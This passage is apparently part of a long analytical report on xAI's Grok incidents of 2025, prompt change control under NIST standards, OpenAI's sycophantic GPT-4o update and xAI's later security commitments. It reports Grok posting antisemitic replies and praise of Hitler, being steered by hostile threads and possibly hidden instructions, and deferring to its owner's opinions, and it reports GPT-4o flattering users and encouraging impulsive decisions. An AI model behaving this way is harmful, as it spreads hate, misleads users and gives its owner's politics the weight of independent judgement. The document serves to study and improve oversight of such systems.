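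None of the 11 instructions mentions Jews, surnames or Hitler, so Grok, whichever model it was, must have either learned those themes from its training text or picked them up from the posts it was given. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the output was unsurprising, because developers first train such models on unfiltered material from the internet.

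Musk's remarks only partly match xAI's explanation. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This overlaps with xAI's account, since a bot told to match the tone of a thread is easy to manipulate, but it puts more emphasis on the users' role. According to PC Gamer, Musk later called the cause "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok, which is closer to xAI's account.

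On July 12, the day of the apology, Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and "mechahitler". He said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation ...". A foundation model is the large general model that a company trains first and then adapts. Musk expected the next foundation model, which he called V7, to be much better.

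If Musk's comment was meant to explain July 8, it conflicts with xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model. Both could be true if the revived instructions triggered the behavior and training shaped what Grok said. Musk may also have been describing the general difficulty of steering Grok's politics. Even so, xAI told the public that it had found and deleted the root cause while its owner was saying that prompt edits couldn't fully solve the problem.

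### Posts that extremists did not prompt

Critics objected that xAI and Musk had put too much blame on users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the Washington Post that the bigger question might be whether the rants came from users prodding Grok en masse or from instructions that were flawed all along.

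Users did prod Grok in several of the worst examples. The user who asked about "this problem" was commenting under a far-right figure's post and plainly wanted an antisemitic answer. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. The "MechaHitler" reply seems to have come after a user made Grok choose between that name and an antisemitic alternative, though Mowshowitz argued that this would not have worked on any other chatbot. He also warned that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything that led to a reply.

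The Steinberg reply is the critics' strongest evidence. Asking who is in a picture is an ordinary request, and in the published accounts Grok was the first to bring up the surname. The troll's post about the flood victims was cruel and inflammatory, so matching its tone could explain some of the hostility, but not why Grok directed it at Jews. The model had either learned to make that connection or found it in other posts. CBS News reports that users noticed Grok apparently drawing on far-right troll accounts.

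Users also told Grok that it had identified the wrong person. It admitted the mistake several times but kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. This can still fit the mechanism xAI described, because a correction doesn't remove the hateful posts above it, and Grok would still have been matching those. But the users writing to it at that point were trying to stop it, so "too compliant" describes its behavior poorly.

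The Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian charity, went further in *When AI goes full Nazi*, writing that Grok produced such content in response to "any related prompt". Grok didn't do so on every subject, though. Mowshowitz found that it was still telling people that Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service had led to deaths, which a far-right propaganda bot would be unlikely to say.

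This evidence suggests that users made the July 8 posts worse and more numerous, but that Grok produced such posts with very little prompting. The objection therefore weakens Musk's claim that Grok was manipulated more than it weakens xAI's statement, which admitted that faulty instructions had made Grok susceptible to what other people posted.

### Two faults in Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 late on July 9, and within a week it was correcting that model too. On July 15 it acknowledged the surname fault, in which Grok 4 searched the web and came back with "MechaHitler". By then xAI had deleted the old instructions and was removing the offensive posts, but other people's jokes about them were still online for the new model to find.

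The other fault appeared when users asked questions such as "What do you think?" Grok 4 reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. It also identified xAI as its developer, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said and aligned itself with that. The Decoder reports that Grok's displayed reasoning included a search for Musk's views when it was asked about US immigration policy, but not when it was asked for the best type of mango.

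The published prompt contained no instruction to do this. Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer, told the Associated Press that Grok's earlier oddities had come from prompt changes but this one seemed "baked into the core" (quoted in SFist, 2025). xAI still addressed both faults by editing prompts. Willison reproduces the line requiring independent analysis and an instruction for Grok to distrust outside sources about its identity and preferences, and to avoid searching for them.

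These were quick patches for behavior that the prompt had not caused, and The Decoder reported that xAI said it was working on a fix to the underlying model. The patches also support Musk's less official diagnosis, at least for Grok 4, because xAI could restrain the model with a few sentences even though its tendency to look to Musk did not originate in the prompt.

### The letter from Congress

Fourteen senators and two members of the House of Representatives signed a letter to Musk dated July 21, which the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025) published. Senators Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, led it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), they sent it the next day. The letter asked for written answers by August 11 to five main questions:

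1. How does xAI reduce the risk that its models promote hate speech, including through its choice of training data?
2. What safety tests does it complete before it releases updates to Grok, and do they cover antisemitism and violence against Jews?
3. Did it follow a different process for the change of May 14, and what checks has it introduced since promising to prevent unreviewed prompt changes?
4. Did it follow a different process for the update of July 4?
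5. Did testing before either update show signs of antisemitism, and if so, why did xAI go ahead?

The third question was probably the most useful, because it asked xAI to account for a specific promise. The fourth and fifth asked about the wrong date, July 4. xAI had already named the July 7 update as the cause, but the letter never mentions it. The company could have answered every question about July 4 truthfully without saying why retired instructions were still in its software or whether anyone had tested the update that revived them.

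xAI is not publicly known to have answered this letter. Later in 2025, Rosen said in an exchange published by her office that xAI had "failed to answer any of our questions". xAI did reply to a separate House letter led by Representatives Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer, which, according to Gottheimer's office, raised concerns about "the internal actions that led to this dark turn". In the reply, obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal, Lily Lim, attributed the posts to an "unintended update" to Grok's code, much as the company had on July 12.

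## Controls on prompt changes and whether xAI's promised measures worked

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, make unreviewed edits impossible and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It has never described in detail how a prompt change gets from an engineer's computer to the live service, so outsiders cannot inspect the process directly. But the usual methods engineers have used for decades to control changes to live systems are a fair standard for judging the promises and what happened afterwards.

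### The NIST controls

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue from NIST, the US government's standards institute, that federal agencies must follow and many private companies borrow from. Two of its controls matter most for prompts. CM-3, configuration change control, requires an organization to decide which kinds of change need approval, review each proposal, accept or reject it, and keep a record. CM-5, access restrictions for change, requires it to let only qualified and authorized people alter the system and to enforce that limit.

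NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general, but they fit a system prompt reasonably well because NIST counts any changeable parameter that affects how a system functions as a configuration setting.

How strict the controls are depends on how much harm a failure could do. CSF Tools' *CM-3*, a reference copy of the control, lists testing before release as a requirement from the moderate level up, but an automatic block on unapproved changes only at the high level. Open Security Architecture's *CM-05 Access Restrictions for Change* assigns no level to dual authorization, in which two qualified people must approve and carry out a change, so each organisation chooses whether to use it. An agency could therefore meet this standard for a moderately important system even if authorized engineers were technically able to skip the review. xAI set itself a stricter rule when it promised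 that its employees would be unable to change the prompt without review.

The catalogue's instruction to consider how a change affects security and privacy is too narrow for chatbots. A reviewer who checked only those two things could have approved the February line about Musk and Trump, which threatened neither.

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI but hasn't finished. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists assistants based on language models among the planned subjects. In a January outline, NIST (2026) proposed including CM-3 and CM-5 in its controls for AI that makes predictions. It plans to follow this with a volume on generative AI and hopes to finish the series in 2027. NIST's 2024 guidance on developing AI models excludes deployment and operation, the stage at which all three Grok episodes happened.

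### The path of a prompt change

Take again the library employee's badly worded line about the old bridge. In a well-run system, the edit would go through these steps:

1. The employee saves the edit in version control, which keeps every earlier version, and writes down the reason for it. The live chatbot still uses the old text.
2. A second person reads the exact lines that changed. A good reviewer asks what the chatbot will now tell somebody who wants the opening hours.
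3. Someone other than the author releases the change, so the author can't slip in another edit after the approval.
4. The release goes through a pipeline, which is software that takes the approved version and installs it. Only the pipeline can write to production, meaning the live system, so nobody can log in and edit the prompt there.
5. The pipeline runs behaviour tests. It puts a fixed list of questions to the chatbot with the old prompt and with the new one, and stops the release if the answers get worse.
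6. The new prompt first answers a small share of users, perhaps 1%, while everyone else gets the old one.
7. Software and staff monitor the answers for complaints, or for a word such as "bridge" suddenly turning up everywhere.
8. If something goes wrong, one command restores the previous version.
9. In an emergency, a person on duty can skip some of these steps. The system records who did so and what changed, and a colleague reviews it the next morning.

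NIST's catalogue has counterparts to most of these steps, including keeping old versions for rollback, limiting who can change production and testing in a separate environment. The gradual release in step 6 comes from software companies' practice. After the May episode, MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* recommended gradual release for prompts and advised companies to use measurements to decide when to roll back.

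The emergency route is useful because a strict two-person rule can delay an urgent fix. G5 Cyber Security's copy of *NIST SP 800-53* includes NIST's advice to weigh that risk when immediate responses are necessary. If @grok starts praising Hitler at 3 AM, the engineer on duty shouldn't have to wake a colleague before switching it off. The route can be fairly safe if it only allows people to restore an old version or turn the bot off, because neither action introduces new text.

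### What tests and trial releases can find

Whether a behaviour test finds a fault depends mainly on how often the fault shows. If it appears in a share f of replies and the testers try n questions, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Testers who ask 100 questions have a 99.4% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of replies, but only a 9.5% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%. They would need to ask about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault.

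Nobody has published how often the May fault occurred, but it was common enough that almost any list of everyday questions would probably have exposed it. The July fault was harder to catch, because a bot told to match the tone of a thread would have given mostly polite answers to polite test questions. Testers would have had to include hostile threads on purpose.

A trial release limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. Mei and colleagues' figures imply that @grok was publishing roughly 26,000 replies an hour in late August 2025. At that volume, a new prompt used for 1% of requests would produce about 260 replies an hour. If one in 20 raised an irrelevant subject, X users would see about 13 such replies in the first hour, compared with about 1,300 if the prompt were used for every request. xAI could avoid even those 13 by first using the new prompt to generate unpublished replies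 to real posts for staff to read.

### Which controls would have helped

The table below shows how these controls would have affected the three episodes, assuming xAI's accounts are accurate. "Stopped" means the control would probably have kept the bad instruction from reaching the public. "Shortened" means it would only have reduced the number of bad replies or the time they continued. The last two rows were added to the nine steps because the July episode involved a fault that those steps handle badly.

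| Control | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control | Shortened | Shortened | Little effect: the prompt file had not changed |
| Required second reviewer | Stopped if the reviewer noticed the line | Stopped | Nothing |
| Separate author and deployer | Nothing | Stopped | Nothing |
| Only the pipeline can write to production | Nothing | Stopped | Nothing |
| Behaviour tests | Stopped if they covered misinformation on X | Stopped | Stopped if they included hostile threads |
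| Release to a small share of traffic | Little effect: most answers looked normal | Shortened | Shortened |
| Monitoring | Little effect, for the same reason | Shortened | Shortened |
| Rollback | Shortened | Shortened | Shortened |
| Logged emergency route | Nothing | Nothing | Shortened |
| Deleting retired instructions | Nothing | Nothing | Stopped |
| Checking the complete text sent to the model | Nothing | Shortened | Stopped |

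The February column is based on Babuschkin's remark that reviewers missed the line. If the line went live in an approved update, stricter rules about who could release it would have made no difference. A test would have caught the line only if it included a question about its subject, although an obvious one, such as who spreads the most misinformation on X, would have been enough.

The May column assumes that one person acted alone. Two people working together could have approved and released the line, as could a reviewer following an order. An emergency route would not have prevented the change either, but if the person had used one, its log would have recorded their identity.

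### Why mandatory review answers May but not July

In May, someone added an instruction to xAI's system prompt without proper review. A control that blocked every edit until a second person had reviewed it would have shown the instruction to someone responsible for questioning it.

In July the harmful sentences were already in xAI's software, and an update brought them back into use. xAI hasn't published the code, but a few invented lines show how easily this can happen:

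```python
text = load_template("grok_bot")
if settings["use_old_rules"]:
    text = text + OLD_RULES
```

The first line loads the approved prompt. The other two add a set of old rules if a setting is on. Suppose the setting has been off for months, and an update to another feature turns it on. The reviewer sees one word change from "False" to "True", but not the old rules, because they are in a file the update doesn't change. Even a careful reviewer could approve the update, and the harmful rules would go live without anyone violating procedure.

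The simplest precaution is to delete retired instructions instead of leaving them switched off. NIST has a control for removing functions that a system no longer needs, and advises particular care when an organisation runs old and new technology side by side. Deleted text is easy to restore because version control keeps a copy.

xAI could also have checked the complete text. Before each release, software would build the whole prompt for a fixed sample post and compare it with the copy that reviewers last approved. Any difference would stop the release until somebody had read it. If the sample went through the same code as real posts, the check would have shown 11 extra instructions on July 7, without anyone having to run the model. Mandatory review would then have been useful in July too, because the reviewers would have been approving what the model was about to receive instead of just one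 of the files that went into it.

### When the person in charge wants the change

Review is a weak control on anyone who can overrule or replace the reviewer. When a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether Musk was the "rogue employee" behind the May prompt change, it replied that Musk "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern", according to VentureBeat. Grok had no information about who made the change, but Musk does control xAI and could have ordered an edit openly.

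The July 6 edits look more like a change that xAI's leadership wanted. Musk had promised for weeks to overhaul Grok, as PolitiFact reported, and xAI published the new lines itself. The company removed the line about politically incorrect claims on July 8, but its revised prompts restored it with a stricter condition. According to The Decoder, such claims now had to rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". xAI evidently regarded the line as a policy that needed better wording. The revised prompts also let Grok ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer.

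An owner is entitled to decide what a product should say, and an edit the owner orders through the normal process isn't a failure of change control. The process can show that the right people approved an edit, but not that the edit was wise or fair.

NIST's catalogue offers little protection against edits the owner wants, because each organisation chooses its own approvers. NIST suggests including security and privacy specialists on the approval board and rotating the pairs who authorize changes to reduce the risk of collusion. But if everyone on the board works for the owner, the owner can still get an edit approved.

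Records are more useful in this situation. A reviewer who has to approve an edit under their own name has a reason to put objections in writing, and the log shows afterwards who asked for the change. Publishing the prompt lets users see the instruction and decide how far to trust the answers. A regulator, or a large customer whose contract allows it, could also demand a correction.

### Published prompts in 2025

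xAI began publishing its prompts promptly, and the files were useful. Outsiders soon found the July 6 edits in them. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of the prompts used across its Grok products. It listed files for Grok 4, Grok 3, the button that explains posts and the @grok bot, as well as text that xAI places in front of API customers' requests. The institute found no comparable openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers.

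xAI had promised that the public could review "every prompt change", but it broke that promise within eight weeks, when the July update used text that had never been in the public files. Willison called the manual updating of those files "clearly not adequate for the job" and suggested updating the repository automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Automatic updates would have kept the templates current, but they might still have missed the July text, which software added separately. To disclose that text, xAI would have had to publish the fixed parts of the complete prompt text.

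Incomplete files can also mislead people. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison guessed on July 10 that two lines in the public prompt had caused the problem. Two days later, xAI blamed other text.

Even an accurate template doesn't show what software inserts into it for a particular request. Some prompts were also missing from the repository. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for a set of characters, including a therapist and a persona told to convince users that conspiracy theories were true. The Future of Life Institute's November list of the repository's contents doesn't mention any of these characters.

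### The repository in 2026

xAI seems to have stopped maintaining the repository by 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, lists the repository as one year old and its last commit as six months old, and rates the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive". The page is undated, but xAI created the repository in May 2025, so the last commit was probably made between late 2025 and mid-2026. The page's summary calls the repository "actively updated", which contradicts these figures.

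In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts for its chat products. He had discussed xAI's files several times the year before, so he probably didn't overlook them, but the post doesn't mention xAI and he may not have counted it as a major lab.

The institute's praise in November and Willison's remark in April can both be correct if xAI stopped updating the files in between. Six months without a commit doesn't prove that the files are out of date, because xAI might not have changed its prompts in that time. That seems unlikely, because it changed @grok's instructions several times in a few days in July 2025. SourcePulse is a secondary source, and the repository's commit history would be better evidence.

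Anthropic has maintained its own archive since 2024 and logs changes to it. This archive also has gaps. According to the institute, it leaves out descriptions of the tools the model can use and doesn't cover the API. Still, it shows that a company can keep publishing prompts through several generations of models.

DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that xAI's machine-written encyclopedia stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without announcing it. This is weak evidence about Grok's prompts, since encyclopedia articles differ from system prompts, but it makes it more plausible that xAI could let a public commitment lapse without saying so.

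xAI therefore kept its first promise only in part. It published more than most of its competitors in 2025, but left out the text that mattered most in July, and by the following year it had probably stopped keeping the files current.

### Review after May

The promise to prevent unreviewed edits is the hardest to judge because xAI hasn't said which checks it added. According to Senator Rosen, the company did not answer when asked by letter.

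The July episode doesn't show that the checks failed. xAI attributed it to a software update, and nobody has produced evidence that an employee edited the prompt without review that month. The company may have kept its promise as worded. But xAI had based that promise on how the May change happened, so it covered only employees who modify "the prompt". In the next serious fault, in July, the harmful text came from software outside the prompt file.

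The July 6 edits also raise doubts about the quality of xAI's review. Either the edits went live without review, which would have broken xAI's promise, or reviewers approved a line that the company withdrew two days later. xAI may have withdrawn the line only as a precaution while engineers looked for the cause, but a careful reviewer would at least have asked for tests on hostile threads before approving it.

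### Monitoring and the 16 hours

The July incident was a direct test of xAI's promised round-the-clock monitoring. The result was poor, as @grok kept running for about 16 hours after the 11 PM update.

xAI said only that it noticed the bad replies in the morning, which leaves room for two rather different failures. If xAI noticed the replies at noon, it had taken 13 hours to detect the problem and then a little over three to switch the bot off. If it noticed them at 7 AM, detection took eight hours, and so did the decision to act. Thirteen hours would point to weak monitoring. Eight hours of known bad replies would suggest that the people watching had no authority to stop the bot, or that they hoped to repair it while it ran.

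Judging by the published times, the team xAI promised in May brought no visible improvement. The July fault began at 11 PM, when a night team should be most useful, yet it lasted about as long as the May fault, which occurred without such a team. In mitigation, offensive replies may have been rare overnight, when fewer people were using the bot. The team may also not have been fully staffed by July, since xAI had written in May only that it was "putting in place" one.

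xAI could have given the team clearer powers. For unauthorized changes to settings, NIST lists three possible responses: alerting designated staff, restoring the approved settings and, in extreme cases, halting the system. The same responses would suit a bot that has started to praise Hitler for any reason. With a rule like that, the person on duty could have restored the version from before the update as soon as a colleague confirmed the first antisemitic reply, and left the search for the cause until later.

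### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A change that passes review can still turn out badly. On April 24 and 25, 2025, three weeks before the "white genocide" replies, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering people, ChatGPT endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviews a model update before release. The company runs automated tests of ability and behaviour, has experienced staff talk to the model, checks it for safety and tries it on a small number of users. The automated results for the sycophantic update were generally good, and the trial users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released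 the update because the trial users had reacted well, and later admitted this "was the wrong call".

The fault came from training, not from the system prompt. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

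How useful a trial release is therefore depends on what the company measures. If xAI had tested July's revived instructions on a few users and counted likes, the result might have looked like a success, because people in a hateful thread may enjoy a reply that joins in. xAI would also have needed staff to read the replies.

OpenAI responded more slowly than xAI had in July. It monitored the update for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The delay is partly excusable because excessive flattery is harder to recognise as a fault than praise of Hitler. The Sunday edit shows that an emergency process can be too strict if it only allows old versions to be restored. When a full rollback takes a day, a quick new instruction may be the best temporary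 fix, though it needs to be reviewed soon afterwards.

OpenAI's response differed most from xAI's in what it published afterwards. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and Willison criticised it as thin. A longer account followed on May 2. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a failure to explain what happened and what they will change. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

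xAI's May statement left out both the instruction and the way somebody had got around the review. The July account was much better, and its list of revived instructions was more exact than anything OpenAI revealed about its reward signals. Neither statement explained the decisions behind the failure in the way OpenAI did when it disclosed that its own testers had expressed doubts.

OpenAI was not fully open either. It gave no test scores, and the Future of Life Institute's November review found that it did not publish its system prompts. Being candid was also less risky for OpenAI, because nobody suspected its chief executive of ordering the flattery for political reasons. To match OpenAI's account, xAI would have to say who approved the July 7 update, what tests the update had passed, and when the monitoring team first saw a bad reply.

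## Growth, staffing and later data exposures at xAI

The five incidents of 2025 happened while xAI was growing fast. Capital spending on its AI business rose about 27-fold between 2023 and 2025, and spending in the first nine months of 2026 was more than three times the total for 2025. Direct evidence from xAI supports only parts of the common explanation that rapid growth leads to weak controls. The company has since put more of its security policy in writing, and two data exposures in 2026 give some idea of whether its practice has improved.

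### Growth in figures

When SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026, it had to publish accounts for its AI business. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, gives figures from 2023 onward. It combines xAI and X throughout, although they merged only on March 28, 2025, so the early revenue and losses include those of a large social network. Capital spending, which is mainly for data centers and chips, is a better guide to xAI's own growth.

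| Period | Capital spending on AI | Company and product changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.46 billion | First version of Grok |
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | Grok 2 |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | Grok 3 and Grok 4; xAI buys X |
| January–March 2026 | $7.7 billion | SpaceX buys xAI on February 2 |
| April–June 2026 | $15.8 billion | SpaceX files to sell shares to the public |
| July–September 2026 | $16.4 billion | Grok 4.5, an app builder and a personal agent called Grok Bot; SpaceX buys Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools |

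The spending figure for April to June comes from SiliconANGLE, and the last figure comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

SpaceX measures its AI computers by the electrical power they are rated to draw. That figure rounded to zero in 2023, then reached 0.3 gigawatts in 2024, 0.8 in 2025 and one gigawatt by March 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

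The AI unit's revenue later rose from $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), to $7.56 billion in the third. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the increase to computing leases, the purchase of Cursor, Grok itself and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. Leasing out computers doesn't require many more people to handle Grok's prompts, so revenue is a poor indicator of how many people could cause another incident.

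### Staff, leadership and security spending

SpaceX's summary figures for the AI business cover spending, computing power and losses, but not headcount. Spending is a poor guide to headcount, because a data center ten times larger doesn't need ten times as many people with access to the system prompt.

SpaceX told investors in its IPO filing that a tight labor market had made it harder to recruit engineers, particularly for AI, and that "continued turnover" might hurt morale and cause other problems as it expanded the AI business. In March 2026, after a series of departures, Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC Investment Group complained in a letter that SpaceX had left this remark out of its filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group's main concern was the value of xAI's assets, but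 a company rebuilding its teams also has to pass on knowledge of which API keys exist and why each rule is there.

SpaceX's discussion of cyberattacks doesn't name a head of security for xAI or give the size or budget of a security team. The security section of xAI's current safety policy doesn't either. So neither document shows whether security staffing kept pace with the rest of the company.

Lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle now. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September. Most of the measures that would have helped in 2025, such as asking GitHub to forward leaked keys, were cheap anyway.

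Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX told investors that his shares would let him elect a majority of the board, and that it planned to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. Outside shareholders therefore can't overrule him if he wants Grok's instructions changed, although public ownership has brought more disclosure.

### What SpaceX has told investors about the risks

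SpaceX's main warning about computer security covers much of what went wrong with the two leaked keys. The possible causes of a breach include "process, coding or human errors", stolen credentials and insiders, and SpaceX says its losses could include source code and model weights. It also says that it can't be sure its procedures will detect or contain an attack promptly, and that it would cover the losses from its own funds.

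The warning is weak evidence about xAI's controls. Lawyers draft such passages broadly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. This one doesn't mention the leaked keys or the prompt changes of 2025, and SpaceX cautions that the past events in its risk section are only examples.

In April 2026, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that a draft prospectus said investigations into sexually abusive imagery made with xAI's tools might cause the company to lose access to some markets. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the later filing also named Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as a source of regulatory and reputational risk. xAI offered those modes deliberately, so tighter change control would not have removed that risk. SpaceX had set aside $530 million by December 2025 for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints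 about sexualized images.

### How growth can weaken controls

A small company can rely on everyone knowing the informal rules. That stops working when many of the staff are new. If a company's headcount grows by a factor g in a year, and a share q of the original staff leaves, the share of employees with less than a year's service is:

N = 1 − (1 − q) / g

If a company doubles in size and loses 20% of its original staff, 60% of its employees are new. If it grows by 10% and loses 10% of its original staff, about 18% are new. These figures are invented, but they show why a fast-growing company needs a technical barrier to enforce a rule such as "ask before you edit the prompt", since most of the staff may never have heard the rule.

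Departures can leave former employees with working credentials. If 500 people left in a year, each with four credentials, and the company canceled 99% of them, 20 would still work. Mergers make this harder to manage because a person may leave one company in the group and keep working for another, so administrators have no single departure date on which to cancel access.

The table separates what is on record at xAI from what the growth explanation adds.

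| Effect of growth | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| More people hold keys | An employee published a key to at least 60 models | Hiring made such a leak more likely |
| New staff can change live systems | Babuschkin said the author of the February 2025 edit had not yet absorbed xAI's culture | A longer-serving employee would have asked first |
| People move between Musk's companies | xAI's organisation chart listed Marko Elez as "X Corp Partner"; he had also worked for SpaceX and X | The key Elez published was left over from that work |
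| Data moves between the companies | One private xAI model had SpaceX in its name | xAI trained it on confidential SpaceX data |
| Staff work to tight deadlines | xAI released the code of its coding assistant about a day after Musk promised to | Haste also caused the security faults |

The explanation in the second row has the strongest evidence because an xAI co-founder gave it himself. Even in that case, the employee's inexperience mattered only because the company let one person's misjudgment reach the public.

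The movement of data may be a growing problem. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the August 2026 launch of Grok Bot. Cursor was developing the product while SpaceX was still buying the company. The engineers took the possibility seriously enough to investigate, but that doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX. SpaceX is also considering combining with Tesla, which would add many more employees and systems.

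Growth made mistakes at xAI more likely and gave managers other things to do, but it didn't prevent them from setting up inexpensive safeguards, so it doesn't fully explain what happened. Anthropic also expanded quickly in these years, and it still arranged for GitHub to forward leaked Anthropic keys to it well before the xAI employee's leak.

### xAI's written commitments on security

xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework on August 20, 2025, six weeks after @grok had praised Hitler. In it, the company presented Grok's public role on X as an advantage for safety, because xAI "monitors public interaction with Grok" and responds rapidly to risks. The July episode, when the bot ran for about 16 hours after a bad update, was a poor advertisement for that claim.

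The document later became the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. In the December 31 version, xAI (2025) cited best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, alongside two published standards for managing AI. The corresponding sentence in the next version still cites the standards but no longer mentions the forum.

That next version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, has the most detailed security commitments. xAI promises to:

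- maintain a written security goal that names the attackers it defends against, including insiders, and review it at least once a year
- encrypt model weights and monitor for unauthorized transfers
- give people access according to their roles, with the least privilege they need, and review that access regularly
- base its security standards on NIST 800-171, a US standard for organizations that hold sensitive government information, and support them with SOC 2 Type II evaluations

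In a SOC 2 Type II evaluation, an outside accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. The company largely decides which systems and controls the evaluation covers, so a favorable result might not reflect how it controls prompt changes.

The framework's sections on security and incidents don't mention API keys. Least privilege should apply to them, and a key that gave one employee access to at least 60 models would be hard to justify under that principle unless the employee's job required them all. xAI also says it may revoke access for accounts involved in a serious incident, but it sets no deadline, and the provision concerns people misusing its systems. A company could follow the framework and still take two months to notice a key that an employee accidentally published.

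The sections on safety measures, security and incidents don't explain who may edit a system prompt or who must approve the edit. This gap is more surprising because xAI lists system prompts among its safeguards, which give the models "high-priority instructions" to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who edited a prompt without review could therefore weaken a safety measure as well as Grok's political neutrality.

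The framework requires a full risk assessment at least once a year, and xAI may repeat parts of it after events such as the release of an updated model, a serious incident, or a change in how xAI uses a model that materially increases risk. A new system prompt does not change the model itself, so an edit like the one in May 2025 would lead to a reassessment only if someone had already recognized it as dangerous.

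Harmful manipulation, one of the framework's four main risk categories, comes closer to describing the Grok episodes. It covers the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. Grok's audience is large enough that a slanted instruction could influence many people. But the replies in the three 2025 episodes were crude and conspicuous, which makes them hard to describe as large-scale manipulation.

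### California and EU rules

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to publish transparency reports that include the steps they took under their own safety frameworks. It also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for reporting "critical safety incidents", as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

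The law defines such an incident narrowly. Its text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, only if this "results in death or bodily injury". It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A California State Assembly analysis notes that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage under the bill.

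Neither leaked key gave access to model weights, none of the prompt changes altered the weights, and nobody has reported an injury. If all five incidents happened again today, xAI would almost certainly not have to report any of them under this definition. But if xAI wrote rules on keys and prompts into its framework, the law would require it to report publicly on how it carried them out.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that helps developers comply with the AI Act. xAI's framework follows the code's chapter on safety and security. Commitment 6, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), calls for enough cybersecurity to keep the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases or access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level.

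Commitment 6 comes closer than anything else in the three texts to covering a leaked API key, because "unauthorised access" fairly describes a stranger using one to query an unreleased model. But the commitment concerns systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. xAI could argue, probably correctly, that strangers querying grok-2.5V for two months posed no such risk. Commitment 6 also doesn't cover an employee who has legitimate access to a prompt and changes it without approval.

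All these rules took effect after the 2025 incidents, so those incidents didn't violate them. The rules also do little to prevent a repeat, because they mainly address catastrophic risks and model theft, while xAI's known failures involved leaked API keys and unauthorized system-prompt changes.

### July 2026: Grok Build uploads whole repositories

Grok Build is a coding assistant that programmers run from the command line. On July 12, 2026, a researcher using the name cereblab published an analysis of the data it sent to xAI. TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that the researcher tested version 0.2.93 by intercepting its traffic.

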